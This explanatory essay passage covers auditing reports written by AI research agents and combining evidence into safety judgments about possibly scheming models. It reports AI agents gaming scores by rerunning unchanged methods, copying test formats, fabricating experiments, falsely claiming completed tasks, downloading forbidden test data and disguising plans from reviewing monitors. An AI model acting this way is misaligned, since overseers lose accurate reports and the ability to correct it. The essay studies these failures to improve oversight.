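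Gemini 2.5 Flash is much weaker than current models, which would probably make much better use of the logs. A better model helps less when it has only the paper, because the text often doesn't contain the facts it needs.

### How many claims to check

Having the record doesn't mean having time to read it, so an auditor usually checks a sample. Suppose a share *d* of the claims is defective, and the auditor recognizes a defect with probability *r* when she checks one. If she picks *n* claims at random, then:

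chance of finding at least one defect = 1 − (1 − *d* × *r*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, she needs *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *d* × *r*), rounded up. This is close to 3 ÷ (*d* × *r*), which she can work out in her head.

| Share of claims that are defective | Checks needed if she recognizes every defect | Checks needed if she recognizes half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

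At three minutes a claim, 59 checks take about three hours. The 2,995 checks would take 150 hours, or five weeks at six hours a day. A reader can therefore use random sampling to find out quickly that a report is full of errors, but would need much longer to find a rare one.

If a reader checks 59 claims, recognizes every defect she sees and finds none, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the claims are defective, but not that all of them are right. The figure of 59 assumes a very large supply of claims. In a report with 200 claims, ten of them wrong, 51 checks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one of the 200 is wrong, she has to check 190 of them for the same chance of finding it, and the report's conclusion may depend on that claim.

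Some defects are invisible to a particular reviewer however many she looks at, but the calculation treats recognition as a matter of chance. Miyai and colleagues' agent produced such a defect while working on a method for telling familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The standard test program feeds the method images in batches, each containing only one of the two sorts. The agent's code adjusted the scores within each batch, which leaked information about the sort of batch into the scores and produced false gains. Specialists see at once that this is invalid, but someone who doesn't know how the batches are made could read the code many times without noticing the error.

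Risk-based sampling concentrates on the places where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. It is better when the auditor has good reason to suspect a particular place. In the hundred runs, for example, unclassified conversations make up 3% of the conversations from runs with the new method and almost none of the rest. An auditor who samples from all hundred runs has to read 199 conversations for a 95% chance of finding an unclassified one. If she samples only from the fifty runs with the new method, she has to read 99, which takes about two hours.

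Other good places to look are the best result out of many runs, numbers that neither a matching program nor a language model could trace, and claims such as "all tests pass" when the log contains no test.

An auditor can't use a risk-based sample to estimate how common errors are in the rest of the report, since she chose the claims because they looked suspicious. The sample also misses kinds of error that nobody anticipated, and an agent could learn which claims auditors tend to check. The auditor could start with the few claims that the decision depends on, then check the suspicious ones, and save some time for a random sample.

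### Putting questions to the record

An auditor who has picked a claim has to find the evidence for it among thousands of files. DiscoveryAgent, the research system with the running memory, has audit agents that search for it. They use the system's code history and its checkpoints, which are states saved for every query, to determine what information the research agents had at a given moment and which files existed then.

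A scientist can ask an audit agent why the system ran an analysis, where the code implements it, or what evidence supports a claim. A read-only version of the agent can search and read, but it can't rerun an analysis or fetch web pages. A second version can also write and run code, but it works in a separate folder so that nobody can confuse its results with the original ones. If an audit uncovers a serious mistake, the scientists can resume the project from an earlier checkpoint.

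Queen and colleagues tested the read-only version in two experiments. The first had no human participants and used the final reports of three systems that had each built a program to classify stars whose brightness varies: DiscoveryAgent, a commercial research system called Kosmos, and a general coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue. The researchers took 50 claims from each report and corrupted 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims per system. They used eight kinds of corruption, including changed numbers, inflated effects, deleted limitations and descriptions of validation that never took place.

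The auditor received all 50 claims and the system's record, and labeled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the average F1 score on DiscoveryAgent's record was 0.965. For comparison, an auditor that caught 24 of the 25 misrepresented claims and wrongly flagged one other claim would score 0.96. Scores were lower on the records of the other two systems, and they fell further when the researchers used smaller models as auditors.

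Without any record, the same auditor scored only 0.27 on DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.14 on Kosmos's and 0.32 on the coding agent's. Labeling every claim as misrepresented would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably flagged few claims when it had no evidence, which would be sensible but leaves most of the errors undetected.

Whether auditors find an error depends partly on how the record is organized. The Kosmos report gave a data coverage figure of 58.7%, when the true value was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the obvious summary file pointed to another file with the true value. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits of that claim missed the deletion. The evidence was in the record, but spread over several experiments.

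Queen and colleagues tested their own system, and the corruptions were harder to detect in some of the three reports than in others. They had other language models rate the difficulty without knowing which system each claim came from, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after they adjusted for these ratings. The more important limitation is that half the claims in the test were false. In a report with four false claims out of 200, an auditor that catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of true ones would find about four errors and raise about seven false alarms.

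### Eight people and 36 errors

The second experiment tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. Queen and colleagues had an AI write a paper about an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project, which predicted how mutations change the way proteins work. Language models then proposed 75 ways to misrepresent the results. The researchers discarded duplicates, those that were too easy to find, and those that nobody could reasonably find in an hour. A language model wrote the remaining 36 errors into the paper.

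The researchers randomly divided eight participants into two groups of four. Everyone received the same paper and code and had one self-timed hour to report errors as if reviewing for a conference. One group could search the code for keywords but couldn't use any AI. The other group also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each reported finding with the list of inserted errors, without access to the group assignments, and the researchers settled two doubtful cases.

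| | Paper and code, no AI | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 |
| Share of findings that matched | 4.8% | 42.4% |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Participants with audit agents found 14 times as many errors as those without (3.50 compared with 0.25 per person). Their findings were also about nine times as likely to match an inserted error (42.4% compared with 4.8%). The first ratio is larger because they also reported 1.57 times as many findings (8.9 × 1.57 ≈ 14).

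Both ratios depend on the single error that the group without AI found. If that group had found one more, 14 times would have become seven times. The counts themselves are safer to report. Four people with audit agents found a total of 14 inserted errors, counting an error once for each person who found it, and four people without agents found one.

The abstract calls these "valid errors", but the count includes only errors the researchers planted. The other 39 findings may include real flaws in the paper, and 20 of the 39 came from the group without AI.

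One group had both the audit agent and the checkpoints and the other had neither, so we also can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. Some of the inserted errors contradicted the agents' logs, which the group without AI didn't have. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding assistant would have been a fairer comparison, because most researchers today would check such a paper that way.

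Even the group with audit agents found only about 10% of the inserted errors per person, whereas the auditor in the first experiment caught nearly all of them. The tasks differed in several ways. In particular, the auditor in the first experiment had to give a verdict on every claim in a list, while people in the second had to decide what to ask about, and an hour isn't long enough to ask about everything in a paper. This difference suggests that the head of the laboratory could have an audit agent go through the whole claim list before she asks her own questions.

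### Inserted errors and natural ones

Researchers insert errors so that they know the right answers. In these two experiments, every inserted error was a false description of work that the record described correctly, so an auditor could find it by comparing the report with the record. Many natural errors are in the work itself, so the report and the record agree and comparing them does not reveal the error.

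Audit agents helped find some errors of this sort in DiscoveryAgent's projects. In the protein project, the system had downloaded the test data it was supposed to predict, although the researchers had told it not to. An audit agent traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers went back to the checkpoint before that round, blocked the source and resumed the project. In the genetics project, the system reported that one class of genes was especially rich in possible drug targets, but it hadn't adjusted for the fact that scientists have studied some genes more thoroughly than others. When the researchers and their audit agents made this adjustment, only the association with one type of drug remained.

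These cases show that audit agents can help with natural errors, but not how many they miss. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results suggest that natural errors are harder to catch. Their language-model verifier wrongly accepted over a third of the unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed. A misattributed number matches an entry in the files, while an invented replacement such as 58.7% usually doesn't. But the verifier was given only three entries for each number, so its narrower access to the record could explain part of the gap.

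Luo and colleagues' experiment hints at the same thing, though more weakly. Some flaws were too rare in the systems' own projects, so the researchers edited the code and logs to create them. With the full record, the auditor's accuracy was 80.0% and 73.5% on the two flaws they name as examples of those created by editing, and 72.5% and 70.0% on the other two. The difference is small and could also reflect the different kinds of flaw.

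The resemblance matters because inserted errors offer a way to estimate how many natural ones remain:

natural errors in the report ≈ natural errors found ÷ share of inserted errors found

If a participant with an audit agent found 3.5 of the 36 inserted errors, the group's average, and two natural errors, the formula would estimate about 21 natural errors in the paper. If natural errors are harder to find than inserted ones, the true number is higher.

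A laboratory could make its tests of auditors more realistic by planting an error in the code before an agent runs it. For example, it could alter the labeling script so that refusals count as honest answers, let the agent finish the project and write its report, and then see whether the auditor notices. The report would faithfully describe a faulty experiment, as reports with natural errors often do.

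### Who checks the checker

Different language models can reach different verdicts when they audit the same report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers from the benchmark of 135, using the same instructions and criteria as GPT-6 Astra, the official judge. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30 papers on integrity, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12.

| | Second judge passed | Second judge failed |
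|---|---|---|
| Official judge passed | 5 | 1 |
| Official judge failed | 7 | 17 |

The judges agreed on 22 of the 30 papers. Both failed most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. If one had passed six papers at random and the other 12, they would have agreed on about 17. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.39.

Having each judge grade a paper several times wouldn't have exposed this problem, because judges that repeated their grading gave the same verdict on at least 93% of the criteria. A laboratory that ran one judge four times could easily mistake its consistency for accuracy.

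The second judge was more lenient toward every group of agents, and by the widest margin toward those from Anthropic, its own developer. It failed their papers on 8.1% of the integrity criteria, compared with 16.7% for the official judge. For agents from OpenAI, which made the official judge, the figures were 1.3% and 3.5%. Judges could be favoring their own developer's models, but with 30 papers the difference could also be due to chance, or to the judges running in different harnesses with different access to files. No human expert settled the individual disagreements, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

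A second auditor is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two auditors misses a share *m* of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*:

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two auditors each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of the errors get past both. That rises to 12% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and with a correlation of 1 the second auditor catches nothing new. Models from different companies may still miss the same errors, for example if they were trained on similar text or if both rely on a log that the research agent could edit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Song in which a different model sometimes caught errors that a reviewer of the same model missed, although the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence.

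The audit agent's answer is also a summary, so it can misattribute a number or leave out a caveat just as the original report can. In one session of Queen and colleagues' human study, the audit agent claimed that the paper contained a statistical inconsistency. The participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim because the two numbers measured different things. If the participant had trusted the agent, they would have reported a false error. The agent might also withdraw a correct claim if a mistaken participant insisted.

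An answer is still easier to check than a report, because it is short and covers one question. If the agent has to name the file and line behind each answer, the reader can find the source in a minute or two. The head of the laboratory can also use the sampling table to check the auditor. If she rechecks 59 claims that the auditor labeled "supported" and finds no mistakes, its error rate on such claims is probably below 5%.

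The answers depend heavily on the questions. If she asks an audit agent whether the lie rate of 24% is correct, it can truthfully say yes without mentioning a problem that could halve the new method's advantage. She learns about that problem if she asks how the script treats conversations that the labeling model couldn't classify. She should therefore also ask open questions, such as what in the record counts most strongly against the main conclusion.

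### What rerunning settles

Readers can settle some questions only by running the code. A person can study a script for hours and still be unsure what it will print. If the output differs from the report, something is wrong with the report, the code or the saved settings. Changing the input can also expose a hard-coded result, since a script that computes the lie rate should give a different answer for different conversations.

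Rerunning the same code on the same data repeats any mistake in either. The agent that adjusted scores within batches would get the same false improvement every time. An auditor learns more by changing one thing. If she put both kinds of images in each batch, the false part of the improvement should disappear.

Luo and colleagues used this approach to test how research systems choose which result to report. Good practice is to choose an experiment by its results on training and validation data and to keep the test data for a final check. The researchers took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only the test scores, so that the worst experiment had the best test score. They then had the systems choose again. AI Scientist-v2 had never picked the worst experiment in 200 trials with the original scores, but it did so 49% of the time with the reversed ones. An ordinary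 record would hardly have revealed this reliance on test scores, because good experiments usually do well on all three kinds of data, so the system's choices would have looked reasonable.

Rerunning an experiment with new training seeds instead tests whether a result was luck. This takes much more compute, since each seed means training another model. In Jansen and colleagues' larger reruns, three of CodeScientist's effects vanished. Neither of Queen and colleagues' experiments tested reruns, because the auditors in both could only read. Their evidence for reruns comes from the case studies, where scientists used the other version of the audit agent to reproduce and extend results.

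Readers still need to read the original record to find out what the agent did, including whether it changed its plan after seeing the first results, how many variants it tried and whether it looked at the test data. A rerun can't show any of this, and the record is reliable only if the agent had no chance to edit it.

The head of the laboratory can start with two checks that don't require training new models. She can rerun the scoring script on the saved labels in minutes, counting unclassified conversations as lies. Having a second model relabel the existing conversations takes more compute, but it tests the weakest part of the evidence. She would need to train new models only if the method still looked promising after both checks.

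## Combining many summaries into a judgement about an AI's safety

The head of the laboratory learns about one training method from the audited report. Before releasing her next model, she has to decide whether it is safe to use, based on hundreds of results, such as tests for lying, attempts to provoke dangerous behavior and studies of the model's inner workings. A safety assessment, which might be a written argument, a risk report or one person's opinion, compresses all these results into one overall judgment.

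*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a safety assessment based on AI research could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to mislead anyone. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps to research whether the next one is safe. The assessment estimates the probability that the next generation is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The estimated risk has to be low, and it has to be calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the models given a 2% risk of scheming should turn out to be schemers.

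Their argument has four main premises:

1. Safety assessments depend on tasks that are hard to supervise. These tasks have no clear standard of success, and people's judgments about them are systematically flawed.
2. Agents that learn from those judgments will make errors, mostly of the kinds that reviewers miss.
3. Research results share assumptions, methods and the models that produced them, so many can be wrong together.
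4. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors. In this case, the correction might come only after a laboratory has released a dangerous model.

If all four hold, a body of research could pass extensive human checks and still give the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

### Tasks without an answer key

A laboratory can't safely give a model real power to find out what it would do with it, so it has to study substitutes, such as smaller models, invented scenarios and questions about honesty. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer about the real model from these results. Experts can disagree about this, with no safe experiment to settle it.

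Engineers who test physical systems list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and look for kinds of situations they have missed. A laboratory could do the same for its model, which would replace some of the judgment with measurements that are easier to check. But if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, covering more situations won't reveal how it behaves outside tests.

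The fourth premise also has an exception, because laboratories get feedback on today's models, whose misbehavior is often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but doubt that methods tested on weaker models will keep working on models more capable than people.

### Errors that reviewers miss

To illustrate the second premise, suppose an agent's reports contain 100 arithmetic mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 badly designed tests, of which they catch 10%. The developer trains the agent until it stops making the errors that reviewers caught, which leaves 10 arithmetic mistakes and 90 badly designed tests. The agent now makes half as many errors, but the same reviewers would catch only 18% of them, down from 50%.

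In this example, the number of errors that reviewers miss fell from 100 to 82, so the reports still improved. The premise therefore doesn't prove that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research. That would happen only if training also taught the agent new errors that look convincing, or if reviewers became careless because they rarely found anything. Both are plausible. Miyai and colleagues' agent fabricated experiments that a reviewer had asked for, and its review scores went up.

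Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no human would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who has only checked human work might not think to look at file names.

Current models still make many errors that are easy to catch. The paper cites developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing a task in 29% of samples. Anyone who knows that a task is impossible can tell that a claim of success is false, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about an open research question.

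### Ten papers with one assumption

The third premise may matter most to anyone who relies on summaries, because it can make an assessment wrong even if every paper is faithful and carefully audited. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do.

Suppose the laboratory initially believes there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming. Ten papers each report one test, which a scheming model passes half the time and any other model always passes. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. If the model does pass all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000.

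Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass every test. The chance that a schemer passes all ten is then:

0.9 ÷ 1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

risk after ten passes = (0.2 × 0.101) ÷ (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025

The risk is about 1 in 40, a hundred times what the laboratory would have calculated by treating the papers as independent. Another thousand papers that rely on the theory would leave the risk at about 1 in 40. A single study of the theory itself would cut it to about 1 in 370 if the study lowered the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%.

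A formula from survey statistics gives a simpler picture of how correlation reduces the value of extra results. If *n* equally good results have errors with an average pairwise correlation of *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent results:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

| Correlation between results | 10 results count as | 100 results count as | 1,000 results count as |
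|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between each pair of results is 0.1, a hundred results count as about nine independent ones, and no number of results can count as more than ten. These figures are an illustration and don't come from Bowkis and colleagues' own model. Real results differ in quality, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of results can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. The formula used here would miss that dependence.

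### How correlated AI errors are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this correlation on a simpler task. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, they asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers counted as about 1.1 independent answers. The correlation between different models was 0.59, at which thirty answers would count as about 1.65.

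When the models saw one another's estimates and revised their own, the spread within each team fell by 93%, but the team members' shared error hardly changed. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily have mistaken the agreement for evidence that the answers were right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the related point that if models share an internally consistent error, it produces no contradiction for anyone to notice.

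There is some evidence that people's errors are less correlated than language models' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families classify the relationship between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, while samples of ten human answers counted as four to six. But Kohli defined the right answer as the one most human annotators gave, so the human majority could never be counted as wrong. This limits how often people's errors could coincide.

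Neither study covered research reports, where the correlation might be higher or lower. But agents do tend to choose the same methods. In Anthropic's April trial of nine automated researchers, the agents all quickly settled on similar ideas unless each was given a different starting point. Agents that use the same method can still make different errors, but a flaw in the method affects all of them.

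Human experts make this mistake too. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages using models whose correlations came from a period when house prices had only risen. When prices fell, the total was disastrously wrong, even though each calculation could be correct given its assumptions.

### Discounting, mapping and rewriting the evidence

One objection to the whole argument is that people already know AI research is unreliable and will trust it less. A laboratory might give a million agent-written papers only as much weight as a few thousand human-written ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence, because people would learn little from the research.

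This works only if the laboratory discounts the papers as a group. Suppose it discounts each paper separately, by assuming a schemer would pass each test 90% of the time instead of 50%. If it still treats the tests as independent, a hundred passes lower its estimate of the risk from 20% to less than 1 in 100,000. That estimate is far too low if the papers share a flaw, even though each paper counts for little.

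Better tools could show readers what results have in common. One prototype gives each project a contract stating the hypothesis and what the agent must deliver, a script that reruns the work with one click, and a display of the assumptions and datasets it shares with other projects. If three projects use the same faulty dataset, a reader can see that all three are in doubt. The prototype's developer hasn't yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working with agents.

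Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how claims depend on one another, with probabilities attached. The calculation for the ten papers is a very small network of this kind. Whoever builds a network has to show the shared theory explicitly and state how likely it is to be wrong, but they can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

A laboratory could also ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, so that people have less evidence to combine, but the laboratory would then depend on the agent's judgment about what is important. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose "compactification", in which an agent periodically produces a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original ones, and the new studies receive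 a higher score when its predictions are more accurate.

This would test whether the compressed version is complete, and people could check a few studies much more thoroughly than thousands. But the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions whether or not they are true. If all ten papers rely on a false theory, a good compressed version will lead the second agent to the same false conclusion, so someone would still have to test the theory.

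### Research with a measurable outcome

Agents' work is easier to judge when a score shows whether it succeeded. In its April trial, Anthropic tested the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The best scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human baseline. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse.

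Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical job in a second Anthropic study, published in August. The agents had to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score. On each test, the score was:

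share of the gap closed = (new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. If there was any test on which a method brought no improvement, its overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on a single test.

Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without any results. The system froze this paper, and a monitoring model rejected the method if the paper and the code differed in any important way. The agent therefore couldn't change its account of what it had tried after seeing the score. These rules target paper-code mismatches and explanations made up afterwards, which are both common in agents' reports.

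The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The researchers hid one test per fault from the agents, and the top method for each fault beat the untrained model on that test. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then tested the models with Petri, a program in which one AI invents conversations to provoke a fault and another scores the response. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

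As a human baseline, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try again after every score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

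They also had an AI monitor read the full logs behind all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning. It found cheating in 39 (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would produce a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that copied a test's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one cheating entry, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its fault.

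The 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitor found. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined agents might manipulate the tests or choose their runs selectively.

### What the scores leave out

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, as measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the check would miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, even though scores for following instructions fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points for five.

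None of the ten drops was large enough on its own to rule out chance. But if the results were independent and only chance were at work, the probability of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. They aren't fully independent, because they use the same 200 prompts and some share a starting model, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. Someone who read ten separate reports of "no significant loss" would have missed a loss that is fairly clear from the results together.

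The paper's wording also changed. Its first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability". The later version drops "reliably", limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures and changes "preserving" to "largely preserving". A reader who saw only the first title and abstract would have come away with a stronger claim than the researchers now make.

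In a related change, the later version replaced "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" with "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" as the test of whether a fix works. The new wording allows for the judgment people used in choosing the benchmarks. A good score shows only that a model does better on what those benchmarks measure.

The checks in this study also depend on Claude models, which proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and acted as both auditor and judge in Petri. Some benchmarks are more independent because they used fixed rules instead of a model to assign scores. But if Claude models tend to overlook a certain kind of deception, several of the checks could miss it.

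In a final experiment, the researchers tried something close to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected model reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That score is impressive for around 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the test covered only the ten faults. A laboratory couldn't conclude from the 65% that the corrected model was nearly as safe as the released one.

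### Judging the work or judging the worker

People can evaluate research by examining its output (reading the report, checking the numbers, rerunning the code) or the process that produced it (how reliable the researcher is and how the work was done). Most evaluations mix the two. For example, a lab head might check a trusted colleague's report only briefly because she has seen years of that colleague's work.

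Evidence about how an AI produces its output matters more as the output becomes harder to check. A laboratory could gather this evidence by studying how the AI behaves on problems whose answers people can verify, or by looking inside the model. For example, it could train the AI on easy problems and test whether its honesty carries over to harder ones that people can still check. If it does, the AI may also be honest on problems that are too hard for anyone to check.

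The weakness of this approach is that it could pass both an agent that has learned to do good research and one that has learned to do research that looks good to people. The two behave differently only on problems where people can't tell the difference. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty, which is that nobody can directly measure whether good performance carries over to a task that nobody can grade. A theory of how models generalize would help, and so would better ways to grade the hard tasks, perhaps by breaking them into easier ones. Some of the easier tasks would still need judgment, and whoever combined the answers couldn't assume that they were independent.

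There are also reasons for hope. Companies that want agents to discover drugs or design products need to know whether the agents' work is any good, as do the laboratories that use agents to build more capable AI, so both have strong financial reasons to solve the problem. Much of alignment research also looks like ordinary experimental science, which people have evaluated fairly well for centuries. If agents can do that part reliably, they can run thousands of experiments on better ways to evaluate the rest of alignment research.

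The comparison with drug development has limits. A drug that doesn't work will fail in a trial, but there may be no such test for a mistaken safety assessment before an AI is released. Commercial solutions could also arrive too late, after AI companies have built much more capable models. And some alignment questions, such as which dangers to expect from systems that don't exist yet, are closer to philosophy than to biology, and people have a poor record of agreeing on questions like that.

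More capable agents may not be enough. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, rejects the assumption that alignment research will keep pace with AI capabilities. It attributes the main delay to structural barriers and a lack of institutional capacity.

### What more evidence could settle

Experiments could resolve several of these disagreements. A laboratory could measure how correlated agents' research errors are by giving many agents problems that human researchers solved after the agents' training data ended, and counting how often they make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues suggest finding out what reviewers miss by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, looks for them. Researchers could also test whether Chen and colleagues' improvements survive extensive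 further training on other tasks, which the original study didn't do. Finally, they could test whether readers discount AI research by the right amount by showing them sets of papers with known errors and asking how confident they are in the conclusions.

Other disagreements depend on judgment. No safe experiment can fully show how a model would behave with power it has never had, so someone has to judge how well the available test results apply to that situation. People also have to decide how much risk to accept, which more research can't settle.

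Two careful people could read the same ten papers, find no mistakes and still disagree by a factor of a hundred about the risk, because one gives the theory behind all ten a 10% chance of being wrong and the other never considers that possibility. The head of the laboratory should ask for an assessment that lists the assumptions its results share, gives the probability that each is wrong, and states what the risk would be in that case. She can then see which of these numbers the conclusion depends on, though she may disagree with them.
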